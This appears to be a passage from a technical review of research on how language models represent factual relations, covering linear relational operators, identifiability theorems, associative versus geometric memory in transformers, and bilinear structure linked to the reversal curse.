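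A similar problem affected two relations, the years in which US presidents were born and elected. OLMo 3 splits a year into a space followed by digits, so the first token was always a space and both operators scored 100%. Moving the space into the prompt lowered the scores to 74% and 79%. Without this correction, the correlation across all 28 relations would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74. The correction is clearly right, but two relations were enough to change the correlation substantially.

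The model associates some names with the wrong entity. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token in the lens was "whistlebl", apparently because of a law firm called Thommessen known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top tokens included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens produced "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. In such cases a wrong attribute does not show that the relation is nonlinear, since the vector may represent the wrong entity.

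Faithfulness was 29 points higher than predicted for names and genders and 24 points higher for landmarks and continents, probably because both relations have few possible answers, which allows success by elimination. Merullo and colleagues left out landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers are Antarctica.

### Frequency, salience and the number of possible objects

Salience cannot fully explain why fathers are hard to decode. Fathers have a better median rank in the lens than universities or currencies, yet faithfulness is 7% for fathers, 59% for universities and 40% for currencies. Faithfulness for fathers, mothers and CEOs is 26 to 38 points lower than the lens score predicts, and all three relations have hundreds of possible objects.

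The controls used by Rohweder and colleagues do not rule out the number of different objects as a cause. Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the average number of subjects per object, which is 1.0 for both capitals and fathers. Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the number of different objects matters, and in their dataset it is 24 for capitals and almost 1,000 for fathers. Popovič and Färber, who used trained probes instead of derivatives, also found lower precision for relations with many objects.

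Rohweder and colleagues published enough figures for a rough comparison across 14 relations. To measure salience without a lens, they had OLMo 3 continue two neutral prompts about each subject and checked whether the right object appeared. It did for 29% of capitals and 11% of fathers. Across these relations, the rank correlation with faithfulness is about 0.8 for the lens score, 0.7 for this measure and −0.7 for the number of different objects. These correlations are so close in strength that 14 relations are too few to tell the explanations apart.

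Frequency and salience may be the same cause, measured in the training text and in the model respectively. A model trained on text in which "Paris" often follows "France" should learn to predict "Paris" whenever France comes up, and the entity lens would then detect this prediction. Rohweder and colleagues did not control for co-occurrence, so it is unclear whether the lens provides any information beyond it.

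The number of objects is also connected with how often each one appears. The same few sports appear repeatedly in text about athletes, but each athlete's father is rarely mentioned. In GPT-J's training text, "Australia" occurs about 3.6 million times and Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, 48 times. A small set of common answers also fits the view that operators extract broad properties, since many athletes share a sport but few people share a father.

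Currencies are an exception. The dataset has about as many different currencies as capitals, and largely the same subjects for both relations, but faithfulness is less than half as high for currencies. The rank in the lens, unlike the number of objects, can account for this difference.

Trained probes provide some evidence that frequency is not the only cause. Mehri and Schütze found that the link between linear readability and later generalization hardly weakened when they controlled for how often subjects occur in text. After they also controlled for recall and for the numbers of subjects and answers, the correlations were still 0.70–0.82. However, they did not control for co-occurrence, and the subject frequency they did control for barely predicts faithfulness in OLMo 3.

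Low faithfulness for fathers could also mean that a good linear map exists but the averaged derivative estimates it poorly, as Valer and colleagues found for tense and language. Frequency or salience might affect how good that estimate is.

Testing more relations of the same kind would narrow the intervals but could not establish a cause, because frequency, salience and the number of objects vary together in ordinary text. Establishing a cause requires an experiment that changes one of them while holding the others fixed. Merullo and colleagues did not attempt one because of the cost of training models on altered text.

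In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text and a small share of examples that compare two entities, such as which of two countries has the larger area. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country that appeared more often in the text. When the researchers made all countries appear about equally often, this tendency weakened and the models learned to compare areas sooner.

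Chan and colleagues measured answers rather than operators, but the same design would work for the father relation. Researchers could train one set of models on texts that differ only in how often they mention people together with their fathers, and another set on texts that differ only in the number of different fathers.

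## Evidence from theory and from models trained on known facts

Two language models could make identical predictions and still represent Paris differently. If a probe for "located in country: France" worked in one and failed in the other, its success would depend on an accident of training, such as the random starting weights, rather than on what the model had learned about text. Theory can establish when this is possible. Researchers can then train small models on invented facts to show how a network stores what it learns, because they know every fact the model has seen.

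### When equivalent models share linear structure

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, compare models that give every token the same probability after every text. Let $f(x)$ be one model's final hidden state at the last token of text $x$, and $\tilde f(x)$ the other's. Suppose that the first model's final hidden states span the whole space, and that the differences between its unembedding vectors do too. This is the diversity condition. If both models also have the same number of coordinates, earlier work had shown that a single invertible matrix $M$ connects them:

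$$f(x) = M \tilde f(x) \quad \text{for every text } x$$

Now let $s$ be a text such as "Paris" and $q$ a continuation such as "is located in the country of". The first model is relationally linear for $q$ if some matrix $A$ and constant $a$ satisfy

$$f(sq) = A f(s) + a \quad \text{for every text } s$$

Replacing $f$ by $M\tilde f$ and multiplying by $M^{-1}$ gives

$$\tilde f(sq) = (M^{-1} A M)\, \tilde f(s) + M^{-1} a$$

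The second model is therefore also relationally linear, with a different matrix. The argument works in reverse too, so either all models with these predictions are relationally linear or none are. When they are, each answer $y$ has a linear probe with weights $A^\top g(y)$, where $g(y)$ is the answer's unembedding vector. Here $A^\top$ is again the transposed operator, now for the final layer.

Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models of different sizes that need not meet the diversity condition. They require the equation to hold only in directions that matter for the possible answers. They also require both the answers and the information used to find them to lie in the part of the space that affects next-token probabilities. The theorem would fail without this second requirement. For example, a model could record the country in a coordinate of the final hidden state at "Paris"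 where every unembedding vector is zero. Another model could scramble that coordinate and still make the same predictions, but a probe that relied on it would stop working.

Under these conditions, whether a relation is linear depends only on the predictions a model has learned, whatever weights it uses to make them. The theorem does not establish that any particular relation is linear, so Valer and colleagues tested the definition with their KL-based probe. The theorem also covers only final hidden states, while most attribute probes use an entity's vector, such as the one for Paris, from a middle layer. Two models with identical final states can compute those states in quite different ways.

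### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models' predictions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map connects their hidden states. In their construction, all unembedding vectors have the same length, and each text's hidden state lies closest to the vector of its most likely next word. The second model has the same arrangement of vectors but assigns them to different words. Texts that continue with "France" might lie next to those that continue with "Belgium" in one model and next to those that continue with "Japan" in the other. If the unembedding vectors are long enough, both models are almost certain of the right word, so their predictions nearly coincide even though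 their hidden states are arranged differently. The team found a similar mismatch between trained image classifiers that performed about equally well.

A stricter measure of agreement does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. If two models' logits are close, their final hidden states are close to being linearly related. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no probability falls below some minimum $\tau$, and then

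$$(\text{logit distance})^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau} \times \text{KL divergence}$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor at least 23 million. The bound is useless in practice, and experiments confirm the problem. A student network trained to copy a teacher's predictions on an image dataset by minimising KL divergence lost concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher, while a student trained to match the logits kept them.

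Theory thus allows two language models with similar training loss to differ in what a linear probe can read, but the ranking of relations by faithfulness was fairly consistent across GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. Marconato and colleagues similarly note that parallel offsets between words occur in models more often than their theorem requires. They suggest that the architecture or the training algorithm may favour solutions with such offsets.

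### Two ways to store a fact

In an associative memory, every entity has an essentially random vector, and the weights connect subjects to objects. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, analyse the matrix

$$W = \sum_x u_x e_x^\top$$

where $e_x$ is the vector of subject $x$ and $u_x$ the vector of its object. Multiplying $W$ by the vector for Paris gives the vector for France plus a little of every other object, because random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular. If each subject has its own object, a matrix for $d$ coordinates can store about $d^2$ pairs, up to logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues prove similar results for MLPs and for a one-layer transformer that has to combine a subject with a relation. The number of weights grows in proportion to the number of facts, and they show that no method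 can do much better. Their result for transformers assumes that different relations never share an answer, which is true of capitals and presidents but not of "born in" and "worked in".

On this account, the stored vector for Paris contains no information about France, so a probe trained on other cities would do no better than chance on it. But the output of the lookup contains the vector for France. If an early layer adds that output to the hidden state at "Paris", a linear probe can read the country from that layer onward. Linear readability in a middle layer is therefore compatible with associative memory.

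The alternative is geometric memory, in which the arrangement of the entities' own vectors encodes the facts. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast the two as scores for whether $v$ follows $u$:

$$\text{associative: } \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v) \qquad\qquad \text{geometric: } \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$$

Transformers were trained on a large graph in which many separate paths start from one root. They memorised every link and saw complete paths to some of the endpoints, then had to produce the path to an endpoint whose path they had never seen. The first step is the hardest, because a lookup table of links would have to trace the whole path back from the end. The models succeeded even on very large graphs, because the vectors $\Phi$ assigned to the nodes also encoded how close nodes were to each other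 along the links.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that limited capacity, the obvious explanation, does not account for such a compact arrangement, and that neither the training targets nor the optimiser does. The geometry appeared even where a lookup table would have been just as compact and easier to learn. In a simpler two-layer model, they found that it arose because training tends to favour large-scale patterns in the graph. They leave open why it arises in transformers.

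### A subject vector as a sum of its attributes

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) applies the geometric idea to facts with several relations. Its main theorem concerns $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, where each relation pairs every subject with a different object from one shared set of $N$. A one-layer transformer can store all $NR$ facts with

$$d = 6R \log_2 N + 1$$

coordinates and an MLP whose width is also of order $R \log N$. Each subject vector consists of $R$ blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code of 1s and −1s for the object. This makes the subject vector a sum of attribute vectors, each of which is zero outside its own block. The last coordinate is free for the number of the relation in the question.

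A small version has two relations, "born in" (number 1) and "worked in" (number 2), and four countries:

| Country | Code |
|---|---|
| Poland | (1, 1) |
| France | (1, −1) |
| Germany | (−1, 1) |
| Japan | (−1, −1) |

Marie Curie's vector has Poland in the first block and France in the second, so it is (1, 1, 1, −1). To answer a question about relation $j$, the MLP computes for every coordinate $v$ in block $\ell$

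$$\max(0,\, v - p) - \max(0,\, -v - p), \qquad p = 2|\ell - j|$$

and adds up the blocks. For "worked in", the second block has $p = 0$ and passes through unchanged as (1, −1). The first block has $p = 2$, which is larger than any coordinate, so it becomes (0, 0). The sum is (1, −1), whose dot product is 2 with France, 0 with Poland and Japan, and −2 with Germany.

The MLP contains no facts about Curie or anyone else. It only selects a block, and for that it has to be nonlinear. Reading a given attribute requires no such selection:

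| Probe | Weights | Curie's score |
|---|---|---|
| born in: Poland | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| born in: France | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| worked in: Poland | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 |
| worked in: France | (0, 0, 1, −1) | 2 |

When facts are stored this way, a probe can distinguish where a person was born from where they worked, even though both relations have the same possible answers.

In the theorem, the length of each subject's vector grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects, so doubling that number adds $6R$ coordinates to each vector. But every subject has its own vector, so the table of embeddings still grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. The construction stores the facts in the embeddings instead of the MLP. For 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a subject's answers contain about 192 bits of information, and the construction represents them with 1,152 coordinates that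 are each 1 or −1.

The theorem also implies a limit on what a probe could find. To hold the answers to two-step questions, such as the country of a person's mother, a vector needs on the order of $R^2$ blocks, or 256 for 16 relations. The paper proves that a model answering in one pass needs either roughly this growth in its vectors or much more storage in its other weights. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids the problem, because the model can then read the country from the mother's own vector.

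### Learned and frozen embeddings

To see whether ordinary training finds such a solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and 2 to 16 relations, with objects assigned at random. As a control, they froze the input embeddings at their random starting values, which forces the model to use something like an associative memory.

With learned embeddings, 128 coordinates were enough to memorise all 65,536 facts of the largest dataset, far fewer than the 1,153 in the theorem. With frozen embeddings, the models needed 512. For eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, the required number of coordinates rose with the logarithm of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned. When they were frozen, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP had a fixed width, and with the square root of the number of subjects if the MLP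 grew too.

The researchers then fitted a linear map for each relation from subject vectors to object vectors and tested it on held-out subjects. The maps were almost perfect with learned embeddings and enough coordinates, but performed at chance with frozen embeddings. This evidence is unusually clean for a probe because the facts are random, so no correlated attribute, such as language or region, can help predict the object.

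The result also shows that having many possible objects does not in itself make a relation hard to decode, at least when a model has memorised every fact perfectly. The number of possible objects has been suggested as the reason fathers and CEOs are hard to decode. Here every relation has 4,096 objects, each belonging to only one subject, so the readout had to produce objects that had never been answers in its training data. It did so from vectors with as few as 128 coordinates.

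### Swapping attributes and replacing all the facts

An accurate readout could still fail to capture what the model uses, so the researchers also edited the vectors. To give a subject a new object for one relation, they followed the procedure for LRE edits but used the truncated pseudoinverse of the readout matrix, which is fitted by regression rather than computed from derivatives. They scored the edits by the geometric mean of two rates: how often the edited answer changed as intended and how often the answers for other relations stayed the same. An edit that does nothing scores zero on this measure but would score about 50% on RAVEL.

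Scores were high whenever the model had enough coordinates. As in GPT-J, inverting the full matrix worked less well than inverting a version that kept only its strongest directions. The best rank was close to the smallest number of coordinates that could store the facts. The researchers report scores at the best rank for each setting, which may inflate them slightly.

Their most telling experiment replaced every fact at once. They froze the trained model, drew new random objects for all subjects and relations, and computed for each subject the shortest vector from which the old readouts would give the new objects. Given these vectors, the frozen MLP answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly. In models trained with frozen embeddings, the same procedure gave near-chance accuracy. An MLP that had memorised particular subject-object pairs could not have done this,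 so the trained MLP must work largely as a general selector, as in the theorem.

### Errors when space runs out

If a model has too few coordinates, the attribute vectors of a subject overlap. In the extreme case, Curie's two countries share a single block, and her vector is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). Poland and France both score 2, while Germany and Japan score −2. The vector still shows which two countries are correct, but not which one answers which question.

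Small models make mostly this kind of error. The table gives results for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, with error types as shares of all errors:

| Embeddings | Coordinates | Accuracy | Right subject, wrong relation | Similar subject, right relation | Median rank of right answer, on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 36 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 3 |
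| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Random guessing | | | 0.4% | 0.2% | about 2,048 |

The researchers conclude that the pattern of errors distinguishes geometric from associative memory. The difference is one of degree, because models with frozen embeddings also confuse relations far more often than chance.

They compare the errors to a language model's mistake of confusing one capital city with another. That mistake gets the relation right but the subject wrong, so it is more like the rare errors in the table than the common ones. It better fits a result of Nichani and colleagues, who proved that a simplified transformer learns the relation before the subject. For part of its training, the transformer would therefore answer a question about the capital of France with the capital of a random country.

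### Probes of pretrained models

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* also looks for linear readouts in five pretrained models with 0.5 to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, the researchers trained a linear map from the subject vector to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token, using 80% of the subjects. They then ranked the entire vocabulary by similarity to the output. The mean reciprocal rank averages 1 for a right answer in first place, ½ for second place, ⅓ for third and so on. Averaged over the five models, it was:

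| Subjects | Input embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

More than half of each score is present in the input embeddings, where the tokens of a name can indicate a person's gender or country. The rest appears in later layers.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, had compiled these facts, so the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that aligns Wikipedia text with Wikidata. They kept only facts for which the model's top three predictions included the first token of the right answer. In three models, the readouts at the best layer ranked that token first for 53–55% of subjects, compared with 14–18% for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy varied widely by relation. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 86% for languages spoken and 35% for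 places of birth.

These results do not show that the finding about large numbers of objects holds for real fathers. The prompt for compiling the data asked for each person's parents and spouse, but the final relations for people are only gender, religion, occupation, main language, and the century, city and country of birth. Several of these have few possible answers.

The probes also do not show that pretrained models store facts geometrically, since an associative lookup in the early layers would produce the same rise in readability. The researchers made their swaps and replaced the facts only in the small models, and describe the evidence from pretrained models as correlational.

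### Family relations and bilinear structure

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, invented facts about 1,000 families of ten people, connected by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. For half of the families, they omitted every statement about fathers and mothers from the training text. A model could still infer these facts from the other relations, since if someone is a woman's son, she is his mother. Models often fail at such inferences, a weakness known as the reversal curse.

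All 27 transformers, each with about 206 million parameters, learned the training facts perfectly. Whether they could infer the missing parents depended on weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Models trained with a weight decay below 1 consistently failed. Above that, some models reached almost perfect accuracy and others failed, depending partly on the random seed.

Kim and colleagues then tested three forms of relation on the models' hidden states:

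| Probe | Form | How they obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $W_r s + b_r \approx$ final hidden state before the object | Derivatives at 10 examples, as in an LRE |
| Translational | $s + v_r \approx o$ | Average difference between object and subject |
| Bilinear | $s^\top M_r\, o$ is 1 for true triples and 0 for others | Ridge regression on 1,250 people |

The probes were tested on families that had not been used to fit them. A probe that recognises only the family and the relation would be right a third of the time. In a model that could infer the missing parents, the bilinear probe exceeded 95% accuracy in layers 6 to 9, while the other two stayed near or below a third. All three probes did badly in a model that could not infer the missing parents.

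The attributes may still be linearly readable, because the bilinear score, like RESCAL's, is a linear probe of the subject once the object is fixed. The probes also differ in other ways, since the linear one comes from derivatives and has to predict a final hidden state, whereas the bilinear one comes from a regression on many labelled pairs and compares two people's vectors at the same layer. Estimating the derivatives at up to 500 examples did not help, so a lack of examples is not the reason. A linear map trained on the same pairs as the bilinear probe would have been the natural comparison, but Kim and colleagues do not report one.

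The LRE's failure here also complicates the frequency explanation, since frequent repetition evidently does not guarantee a good LRE. The training text contained 1,000 shuffled versions of every family, and training made 20 passes over it, so each fact appeared 20,000 times. Merullo and colleagues found successful operators for relations whose subjects and objects co-occurred only a few thousand times on average.

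The bilinear form $s^\top M_r\, o$ equals $o^\top M_r^\top s$, so the transpose of the matrix for "husband" should work as the matrix for "wife". Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give one for "father". In the model that could infer the missing parents, both predictions held with high accuracy in the same middle layers, but they failed in the other model.

The bilinear structure also predicted whether editing one fact correctly updated the facts that follow from it. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned part of one layer to change a woman's husband, then asked about related facts, such as who the new husband's wife is and who the children's father is. Nearly every edit changed the husband, but only models that had overcome the reversal curse usually updated the other facts as well. Across models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe explained 94% of the variance in how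 well they updated these other facts. Many models learned either the whole structure or almost none of it, so this figure may largely reflect a difference between two groups. Edits to layers 1 to 4 updated the other facts best, although the bilinear structure was strongest in later layers. This resembles the finding that subject vectors are easier to edit in early layers and easier to read in later ones.

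### From toy models to pretrained ones

Names of several tokens are one obstacle to applying these results to pretrained models. In the random-fact experiments, each entity is a single token with its own learned vector, which can hold all its attributes from the start. A name of several tokens has no such vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* tests an intermediate case, a one-layer transformer trained on sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. Linear readouts from the input embeddings got 71% of answers right for held-out subjects when names consisted of several word tokens, compared with over 97% in a similar experiment with one token per entity. A pretrained model has to combine the tokens first, and its early layers may well do this by an associative lookup. Later layers could then select from the combined vector, and each account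 would be right about a different part of the network.

The selector is the part of the theory that researchers could test most directly in a pretrained model. They could build a subject vector for an invented person from the readouts of several relations, insert it at a middle layer, and ask the model about each attribute. If the model answered most of the questions correctly, that would suggest that its later layers select attributes much as the small MLP does.

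There is less reason to expect the bilinear structure in pretrained models. It appeared only with a weight decay of at least 1, about ten times the value commonly used in pretraining, and in a closed world where many examples spelled out every relation in both directions. Kim and colleagues did not look for it in pretrained models and think it unlikely that one geometry covers all of these models' knowledge. In the family experiments, the reversal curse occurred together with the absence of the structure, and the curse was first reported in ordinary language models.
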